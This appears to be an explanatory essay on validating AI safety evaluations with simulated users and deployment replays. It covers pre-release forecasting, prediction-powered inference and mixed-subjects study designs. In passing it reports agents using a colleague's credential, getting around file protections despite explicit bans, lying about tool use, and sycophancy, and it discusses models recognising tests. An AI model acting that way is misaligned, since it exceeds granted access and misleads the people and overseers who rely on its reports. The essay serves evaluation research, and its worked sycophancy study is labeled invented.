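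When a judge compared audits built from recorded sessions with other real sessions, it picked the audit as more realistic 42% of the time. It picked the unaltered source sessions 43% of the time, and audits invented from scratch 29% of the time. Five of the 900 audits contained a remark that might have been about being tested, and none contained a clear one, though a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

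These figures don't show that the auditor writes convincing user messages. The judge read whole transcripts, including the real opening, and 92% of the variation in the win rate came from which session the audit started with. A few artificial messages at the end of a long real session may have little effect on the judge's decision. But the tested agent reads the same mixture of real and artificial messages, so the method may still be good enough to hide the test.

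The audits also can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary work, because the evaluator created the opportunity to misbehave. Agents used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions when it was within reach, but nobody knows how often one is within reach in practice. The audits are more informative for comparing agents. When the project's instructions explicitly forbade getting around file protections, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing so entirely, but Kimi K3 continued. This fits a warning from Kimi's developer, Moonshot, that the model can be excessively proactive.

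### Replaying conversations before a release

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation removes the simulated user altogether. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after removing identifying details. Keep each conversation up to the sampled message and discard the rest.
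2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. Have a grader model label the replies for known kinds of misbehavior. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare.

If a recorded conversation has six user messages and the sample falls on the fourth, the new model sees the first four user messages and the old model's first three replies. It writes the fourth reply, and the test ends. The people in these conversations were natural users, so neither the simulator gap nor the participant gap affects the messages the new model reads.

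Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four versions of GPT-5, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their final forecasts after the model's release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for earlier versions were retrospective.

They express errors as a ratio, dividing the larger of the forecast and the actual rate by the smaller. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast of 15 and a forecast of 6.67 are both off by a factor of 1.5. That was also the median error, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies, show how much the errors varied:

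| Behavior | Rate with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Assisting violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

(Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search.)

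OpenAI's best-known figure is that the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. That is 12 of the 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Across all 27 changes, the simulation was right in 20 cases, or 74%. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7 of the 13 larger changes and 16 of all 27.

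The 92% doesn't tell a developer how reliable any particular forecast is, because before release the developer doesn't know which rates will change a lot. Williams and colleagues also compared their forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the assumption that every rate would stay the same. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviors, and on their main statistical measure it was no better overall. It was closer for 8 of the 11 rates that changed substantially, but for only 3 of the other 9. The simulation is therefore most useful when a rate has changed substantially, as it did for lying about tools, but it may also produce false alarms when little has changed.

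The calculator hacking forecast was off by a factor of 21 and got the direction of change wrong. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the users and the model were the same as in reality, any remaining difference had to come from the replay software. Most of the largest errors came from this source. With perfect software, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict who will use a new model.

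Replays also look real to the model. When asked whether a transcript came from a test, GPT-5.2 said yes for 5.1% of replays and 5.4% of real conversations, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from ordinary evaluations. This is to be expected for chat, where everything before the reply is real. Coding agents are harder to replay, because they read files and send requests that may no longer work. The researchers took about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and had another model simulate the tool results. A judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about chance, when the simulating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only network services.

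OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A behavior at that rate would appear once on average in a sample of 200,000 replies, with a 37% chance of not appearing at all. It would still occur 500 times a day on a service that handles 100 million messages a day. Developers need tests that deliberately provoke rare but catastrophic failures.

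Outside researchers can replay conversations from WildChat, a public collection, instead of private records. With 100,000 WildChat conversations, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT data. The WildChat replays identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time. The WildChat conversations in this test date from 2023 and 2024, so a newer public collection might do better.

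### What replay cannot show

Replay doesn't show how the person would have responded to the new reply. Suppose a user is convinced that a medicine is poisoning her, and the new model corrects her where the old one agreed. The replay records the better answer, but not whether she accepts it, keeps arguing or switches to a chatbot that agrees with her. Williams and colleagues found that simulating further turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts, but they were forecasting how often the model writes bad replies. To learn what the user does next, they would again need a simulated user, with all the errors that brings.

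The old model also shaped the recorded conversations. A user's tenth message comes after nine of the model's replies, and it might have been different if those replies had been more flattering. In *PRISM-X*, flattery by real users and flattery by chatbots encouraged each other, and replaying a single reply can't capture that effect. The evidence so far suggests that the old model's influence matters little between successive versions of GPT-5, since conversations from GPT-5.2's users and from GPT-5.4's gave fairly similar results. A chatbot that remembers its users for years or acts on their behalf could change conversations far more.

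Future users may differ from past ones for other reasons, such as new tools, the school year or events in the news. For the typical kind of misbehavior, the rate varied more within one model's period of use than between one model and the next, although system updates during that period may explain some of that variation. The sample also leaves out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and everyone who doesn't let OpenAI use their data. If people choose temporary chats because the subject is sensitive, the replays miss some of the conversations that matter most.

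Finally, the forecasts cover what models write, as labeled by a grader model, but not how it affects the people who read it. GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional reliance in 32.1 of every 100,000 replies. That rate would be the same whether 32 people each received one such reply and ignored it or one lonely person received all 32. In the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, people's final answers often omitted a relevant condition that the chatbot had mentioned. A replay of those conversations would have scored only the chatbots' replies and missed that part of the failure.

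## Study designs that would establish carry-over

An evaluator needs real people to learn what people do after reading a chatbot's reply, but doesn't need them for every test. A well-designed study can show how far a simulator's results carry over to real people, and sometimes the study's data can be used to correct the simulator's results.

### How simulation papers check themselves

Hullman and colleagues reviewed how social scientists justify using simulated participants, drawing mostly on a collection of 53 studies that compare language models with people. Researchers typically show that a model matches people on some tasks, then use it or suggest using it on related tasks that have no human data. Hullman and colleagues call this heuristic validation, because nothing guarantees that the match extends to the new tasks.

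The papers offer many kinds of evidence that simulated people match real ones. Some check whether simulated effects have the right direction and are statistically significant, or whether their sizes correlate with human ones. Some measure how well the model predicts individual answers, or test whether readers can tell simulated text from real text. Others compare simulated answers with economic theory or with an expert's expectations, and one study compares a model's internal activity with brain scans.

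Several of these checks are hard to fail. One study of consumer demand counted it in the model's favor that simulated shoppers generally bought less as prices rose, but also counted the exceptions in its favor, as possible discoveries. In a replication of 156 experiments from psychology and management, language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. If a single model had both rates, a significant effect in its simulations would be almost no evidence that people show the effect.

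Only one of the 53 studies, the trial with 70 American survey experiments, both tested a model on new scenarios and compared its predictions with human forecasts of the same results. Hullman and colleagues accept heuristic validation for exploratory work, such as choosing which of many designs to try with people, but not for confirming a result. Testing a chatbot to decide whether to release it is closer to confirming a result.

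### A validation study for one sycophancy test

Suppose a developer has an agreeable chatbot in use and a candid replacement ready. In her simulated test, fewer users of the candid chatbot keep a false belief about a medicine. She can find out whether this holds for her real users in five steps:

| Step | What she compares | Gap it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the people, setting and outcome | Nothing yet | Neither |
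| 2. Register the simulator's forecast | Nothing yet | Neither |
| 3. Run a twin experiment | Simulated users and paid participants | Simulator gap |
| 4. Follow natural users in a randomized rollout | Paid participants and natural users | Participant gap |
| 5. Repeat with new chatbots and tasks | Forecast errors across studies | Whether either gap changes |

In the first step, she might specify adults in Britain who use the free app and express a false belief about a medicine they take. The setting is their own phone, without payment or a time limit. The outcome is whether they still hold the belief after the conversation. To measure this the same way in all three groups, she asks everyone the same question as soon as the conversation ends. She can ask only the two human groups again a week later, because simulated users don't live through that week. She also decides in advance to switch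 chatbots if the share of users who keep their false belief falls by at least 3 percentage points.

Next, the researcher fixes the simulating model, its prompt and the source of its personas, runs the simulation, and publishes the predicted effect before recruiting anyone. Otherwise, she could try many simulators and report only the one that matched the human results. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, show how much the choice of model and prompt can affect a result. They had five GPT models label financial headlines as good or bad news, using nine prompts each, and then related the labels to stock returns. Changing only the model or the prompt could reverse the direction of the relationship.

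She should check the simulation for user drift with negative control outcomes before she registers it. She should also register a simple rival forecast, such as no change at all. (Deployment Simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than that assumption.)

For the twin experiment, she recruits 800 people whose answers to a questionnaire reveal a false belief about a medicine they take, and randomly assigns 400 to each chatbot. The participants speak as themselves and don't know which chatbot they have. Each person has a simulated counterpart, built from their questionnaire answers, that talks to the same chatbot under the same time limit and answers the same question. Afterwards she gives every participant the correct information.

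For the rollout, the app randomly gives half of its users the candid chatbot and leaves the others with the agreeable one. Few users mention a medicine at all, so she counts only those who express a false belief about one in their first message after the assignment, before either chatbot has replied. Counting everyone who mentions a false belief during the month could undo the randomization. Users who find the candid chatbot unpleasant may stop asking it about medicines, and the two groups being compared would then no longer be alike.

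People who dislike being corrected may also skip the final question, which would make the candid chatbot look more persuasive than it is. She therefore reports the response rate for each chatbot, as List recommends for attrition. She also measures how often each chatbot endorses the false belief, which doesn't depend on anyone answering.

The invented results below assume about 1,000 eligible natural users per chatbot:

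| Who talks to the chatbot | Keep the belief, agreeable | Keep the belief, candid | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users (forecast) | 82% | 50% | 32 points |
| Paid participants | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Natural users | 66% | 58% | 8 points |

The reduction among participants has a 95% interval of about 13 to 27 points. The forecast of 32 is outside that interval, so the simulator predicted the right direction but overestimated the effect. The reduction among natural users has an interval of about 4 to 12 points. That is above her threshold of 3, so switching is the right decision, even though the benefit is only a quarter of what the simulation predicted.

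If she had gone straight from the simulation to the rollout, she would have seen an error of 24 points without knowing its source. The twin experiment attributes 12 of those points to the simulator and the remaining 12 to the difference between paid participants and natural users. A better simulator of paid participants would remove only the first 12.

A small study can make a simulator look validated when it isn't. With 50 participants per chatbot, the interval for the human effect would have run from about 1 to 39 points and included the simulator's forecast. To show that the simulated and human effects are within 5 points of each other, the whole interval for their difference must lie between −5 and +5. That takes at least 700 participants per chatbot even if the two effects are identical, and more for a good chance of showing they are that close.

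She can run the rollout only if both chatbots are safe enough to release. For users in crisis, she may have to stop before step three and rely on clinicians and recorded conversations.

### What counts as one observation

This study involves thousands of people but provides only one comparison between a forecast effect and a real one. More participants would make the human result more precise, but they wouldn't show whether the simulator also works for other pairs of chatbots, because each pair is a single observation for that question.

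*PRISM-X* illustrates the difference. Kirk and colleagues collected 8,473 conversations with people, but the correlation of 0.98 between simulated and human rankings comes from four chatbots. A standard way to find the uncertainty in a correlation r across k chatbots is Fisher's transformation:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with a standard error of 1/√(k − 3).

A correlation of 0.98 between simulated and human results across four chatbots has a 95% interval of about 0.33 to 1.00 (Fisher's z = 2.30, standard error 1). A correlation of 0.8 across thirty chatbots has an interval of about 0.62 to 0.90, so it would be much better evidence that the simulator ranks chatbots well in general.

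The wide interval applies only if the four chatbots are a sample from some larger group. For someone who cares about just those four, the uncertainty comes from the people who ranked them. Fisher's formula also assumes independent observations, but all four chatbots were versions of Llama. Four unrelated chatbots would have been a more varied test.

The same reasoning applies to tasks. An evaluator who tests one false belief with 1,000 people learns a lot about that belief but little about others. Hullman and colleagues describe a remedy that Benjamin Manning and John Horton used for economic games. The researcher lists every scenario the claim should cover, then tests a random sample of them with people. The developer could combine 40 false beliefs with five ways of expressing them to get 200 scenarios, then draw 40 at random. She would use 20 to choose the simulator's prompt and the other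 20 to measure its accuracy.

Because she drew those 20 scenarios at random, the simulation's accuracy on them is a fair estimate of its accuracy on the whole list, even if the simulating model saw some of the scenarios in training. It isn't evidence of accuracy on scenarios outside the list.

### When simulated answers could replace human ones

Ludwig and colleagues set out the conditions that must hold for a researcher to use a language model's answers without collecting human ones. The first is that there is no training leakage, meaning that the test material doesn't overlap with the model's training data. If it does, the model's accuracy on a published experiment may not predict its accuracy on a new one. Most developers don't publish their training data, so an evaluator usually has to write new scenarios after the model's training has ended, or sample them at random from a complete list.

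The other condition is that the model's errors cancel in the particular averages a researcher uses to estimate an effect. Ludwig and colleagues prove that a model meets this condition for every such estimate only if it reproduces the human measurement exactly. Even small errors distort the estimated effect if they differ between the two chatbots.

Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration with text labels that were 90% accurate. An analysis that treated these labels as correct was biased by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

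To show that the model's errors cancel, an evaluator would have to collect the human data that the simulation was supposed to replace. Ludwig and colleagues therefore recommend collecting human answers for only a random part of the sample, measuring the model's error there, and subtracting it from the estimate for the rest.

One test of this correction used bills from the United States Congress, which trained readers had already labeled by topic. Language models labeled every bill in random samples of 5,000, and the correction used the readers' labels for only 250 bills in each sample. The uncorrected estimates were often badly biased, but the corrected ones were almost unbiased, and their confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. Results were similar with 125 human labels per sample.

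A sycophancy study may need more than 125 people, because people react to the same chatbot in very different ways, whereas trained readers mostly agree about a bill's topic. With 125 participants split between two chatbots and no simulated data, the margin of error for the reduction in false beliefs would be about 17 percentage points.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects a simulation in the way Ludwig and colleagues suggest and uses it to make the human estimate more precise. The version described here comes from *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023).

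Suppose the developer wants to know what share of users keep their false belief after talking to the agreeable chatbot. For n participants, she has the real outcome Y, which is 1 if the person keeps the belief and 0 otherwise, and the outcome S of the person's simulated counterpart. She also simulates N more people who filled in the questionnaire but never talked to the chatbot. Her estimate is the simulated average plus the average human-minus-simulated error:

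estimate = (average of S over the N extra people) + (average of Y − S over the n participants).

For example, if 70% of 200 participants keep the belief and 84% of their simulated counterparts do, the average error is −14 points. If 82% of 5,000 extra simulated users keep it, the estimate for real people is 82 − 14 = 68%. This is slightly below the participants' 70% because their counterparts are a little more stubborn than simulated users in general, which suggests that the participants are also more stubborn than real people in general.

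A constant bias in the simulator does not affect the estimate. If every simulated rate were 10 points higher, the first term would rise by 10 points and the second would fall by 10 points.

When the simulator is poor, though, its noise can make the estimate less precise than the human data alone. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore add a weight λ:

estimate = Ȳ + λ(S̄_N − S̄_n)

Ȳ is the participants' average, S̄_N the simulated average for the extra people and S̄_n the simulated average for the participants' counterparts. A weight of 1 gives the formula above, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulation. With unlimited extra people, S̄_N has no sampling error, and the variance of the estimate is

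(σ_Y² − 2λρσ_Yσ_S + λ²σ_S²) / n.

Here σ_Y and σ_S are the standard deviations of the real and simulated outcomes, and ρ is the correlation between them. The variance is smallest when λ = ρσ_Y/σ_S. Putting this value back into the formula gives

σ_Y²(1 − ρ²) / n.

The human data alone have a variance of σ_Y²/n, so with the best weight, n people are worth n/(1 − ρ²) people. For 200 participants:

| Correlation ρ | Worth this many people |
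|---|---|
| 0.2 | 208 |
| 0.3 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 267 |
| 0.9 | 1,053 |

The first row shows roughly what digital twins would contribute, judging by those Peng and colleagues built. Hullman and colleagues report similarly modest gains in practice. In one study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human ones helped no more than adding 1,275 human decisions would have, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. Another team, using 100 human responses from each of two large social surveys, gained up to 14%.

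The gains are small because ρ measures how well the simulator predicts each observation. A simulator that gets the average exactly right but cannot predict who will keep the belief has a ρ of zero and adds nothing. GPT-4o came close to this in *PRISM-X*, where its overall rankings were excellent but its individual rankings were poor. In an evaluation with many different tasks, a simulator can also raise ρ by predicting which tasks are hard, so the method may help more there.

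The extra simulated users must also represent additional people. If the developer simulates the same 200 participants 1,000 times each, S̄_N and S̄_n are averages over the same people and differ only by random variation between runs, so she gains almost nothing.

PPI assumes that the participants and the extra people are random samples from the same population, and that the simulator wasn't trained on these participants' answers. The human sample must also be large enough to estimate the error and the weight reliably. The simulator doesn't have to be accurate or unbiased.

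### Mixed-subjects designs

*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) uses prediction-powered inference (PPI) to plan experiments. It takes human responses as the gold standard and treats the model's predictions as potentially informative observations. The correlation in the PPI formula measures how interchangeable the two are, and the researcher uses it to decide how many people and how many predictions to pay for.

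van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, extend this to treatment effects. In one version, the developer simulates each extra person with both chatbots:

effect = (average simulated difference between the chatbots) + (average error with the candid chatbot) − (average error with the agreeable chatbot)

In the invented study, the simulated difference is −32 points. The average error is 0 with the candid chatbot and −12 with the agreeable one, so the corrected effect is −32 + 0 + 12 = −20 points, which matches the effect among participants. User drift can make the two errors differ. The formula corrects for this and every other source of error, provided the researcher assigns people to the chatbots at random.

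van Loon and Kanopka also show how to divide a budget. With $5,000, a cost of $5 per person and 1 cent per prediction, the best plan in their example is to recruit 970 people and simulate 7,500 others under both conditions. The standard error is 0.043, compared with 0.060 for spending everything on 1,000 people. The simulation is almost as valuable as doubling the number of participants.

That example uses artificial data, in which the predictions are the real outcomes plus noise and correlate with them at roughly 0.64 and 0.77. With a correlation of 0.2, the 970 people would be equivalent to about 1,006, so the developer would gain almost nothing over recruiting 1,000 people.

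A researcher can avoid paying for useless predictions by running a pilot study first. She tests about 100 people and their simulated counterparts, estimates the correlation between the two sets of responses, and then decides whether to use simulation in the main study. Hullman and colleagues add that a researcher with enough human data to estimate the simulator's bias reliably may already have enough to answer her question. The extra complexity of simulation is easiest to justify when each participant is expensive and a small gain in precision matters, as in a trial with patients.

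### People the study never reached

None of these corrections help with people who had no chance of being in the human sample. Each correction is the simulator's average error among participants, so the method can't detect a different error among people who couldn't have been sampled.

Transportability is the question of whether an effect measured in one population can be used to calculate the effect in another. The usual calculation divides people into groups x and weights each group by its share of the target population:

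effect in the target population = Σ (effect in group x) × (share of group x in the target population)

Suppose the candid chatbot reduces false beliefs by 24 points among people who rarely use chatbots (light users) but by only 4 points among heavy users. If 80% of the participants are light users, their average reduction is 0.8 × 24 + 0.2 × 4 = 20 points. If only 20% of the app's natural users are light users, the average is 0.2 × 24 + 0.8 × 4 = 8 points. The difference in who took part would then explain the whole participant gap in the invented study.

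This calculation assumes that every group in the target population appears among the participants, and that people in the same group respond alike inside and outside the study. The developer can check the first assumption for any group she has measured. The second is harder to check, because payment or observation may make even heavy users read more carefully than they would at home. Weighting does not correct for such changes in behavior. If the reweighted result matches the result from the rollout, she has some evidence that both assumptions hold.

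Suppose no heavy users had joined the study. The simulator predicts a reduction of 32 points for everyone, but the participants, all light users, show a reduction of 24. PPI subtracts the 8-point difference everywhere and estimates a reduction of 24 points, three times the true figure of 8. Adding 10,000 simulated heavy users wouldn't help, because PPI would apply the light users' correction to them too.

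Hullman and colleagues describe a newer method for human samples that don't match the target population. It combines a model of who took part with a model of how people respond, and the estimate is valid if either model is correct. The method is useful when the sample has few heavy users. If the sample has none, the developer has no data to check what the response model predicts for them.

### Harms that take months to appear

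Dependence on a chatbot, or a delusion that grows over many conversations, takes longer to develop than a twin experiment lasts. Researchers often deal with such delays by using a surrogate outcome, something they can measure early in place of the outcome they care about:

later effect = (effect on the surrogate) × (change in the later outcome per unit of the surrogate)

In the invented study, the surrogate could be whether a participant keeps the false belief. If keeping it makes a person 10 percentage points more likely to stop taking the medicine within a year, then reducing the share of people who keep it by 20 points should reduce the share who stop by 2 points.

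This works only if the chatbot affects the later outcome entirely through the surrogate, and if the link between surrogate and outcome is the same for both chatbots. A candid chatbot might correct people's beliefs but also annoy some of them, who then take their questions to a forum that tells them to stop. The belief question at the end of the conversation would miss this harm. The 10-point figure must also be a causal effect. If it comes from records of who stopped, some other trait, such as distrust of doctors, may have caused both the false belief and the decision to stop.

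User ratings are an easy surrogate to collect, but for sycophancy they could rise while users' long-term wellbeing falls. The sycophantic chatbots that people preferred in *PRISM-X* also did more to build a relationship with the user, and Kirk and colleagues warn that both traits may do harm in the long term. A developer who treated high ratings as a sign of future wellbeing could therefore count a harmful change as an improvement.

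Inferring a later outcome from simulated users takes two steps, first from the surrogate measure in simulation to the same measure in real people, and then from that measure to the outcome. A twin experiment tests only the first step. To test the second, the developer has to follow people for months, because early effects can fade, as they did in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

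She could follow the two groups in one rollout for six months to learn how well the early measurements predict the later ones. She could then use the early measurements for the next few releases, repeating the long study from time to time. But if the early results show that one version is harmful, she should end the comparison and do without the long-term data.

### Whether validation expires with each new model

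Critics can object, with some justification, that a study like this takes months and that the developer will have a new chatbot and a better simulator by the end. However, a change of chatbot has different consequences from a change of simulator.

When only the simulator changes, the developer can reuse the human data. As long as she has kept both chatbots, she can run the new simulator on the same 800 questionnaires and compare the results with what the participants did. That takes hours and requires no recruiting. She has to keep the human conversations out of the new simulator's training data, as Zhou and colleagues did with theirs. She can also put off this rerun by using a simulator with downloadable weights, which stays the same until she replaces it.

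When the chatbot under test changes, the developer needs new participants, because data from the old chatbot can't show how people will react to the new one. This doesn't always require a full study. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard ones. The developer should then report whether the agents rank the same with people as with simulators.

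Zhou and colleagues also repeated their evaluation with a second agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the ranking of simulators by realism largely held. This suggests that the most realistic simulator for one agent is often among the most realistic for another, though two agents are a small sample. The most realistic simulator also isn't always the best at predicting success.

Old studies also keep some value as a record of the simulator's errors. If its forecasts overstated the real effect by 30% to 70% in each of 20 releases, the developer has reason to expect a similar error for the next one. Each release adds only one observation, so this record grows slowly, and it is most useful when a new chatbot resembles the earlier ones.

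Mixed-subjects designs avoid much of the problem because every new estimate includes its own human data and doesn't rely on an earlier validation. Ludwig and colleagues point out that the corrected results are all estimates of the same human quantity, whichever model or prompt the researcher uses. Replacing the simulator therefore changes the estimate's precision but not what it measures.

The cost of testing real people is also modest for a company that trains chatbots. *PRISM-X* paid its 530 participants £12 an hour for an average of 52 minutes, or about £5,500 in total, not including recruitment fees and researchers' time.

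A new study is most important when a chatbot can do something no earlier chatbot could, such as remember users for years or phone them. The record of past errors then contains no comparable case, and the simulator's training data may contain few descriptions of how people react to such an ability.
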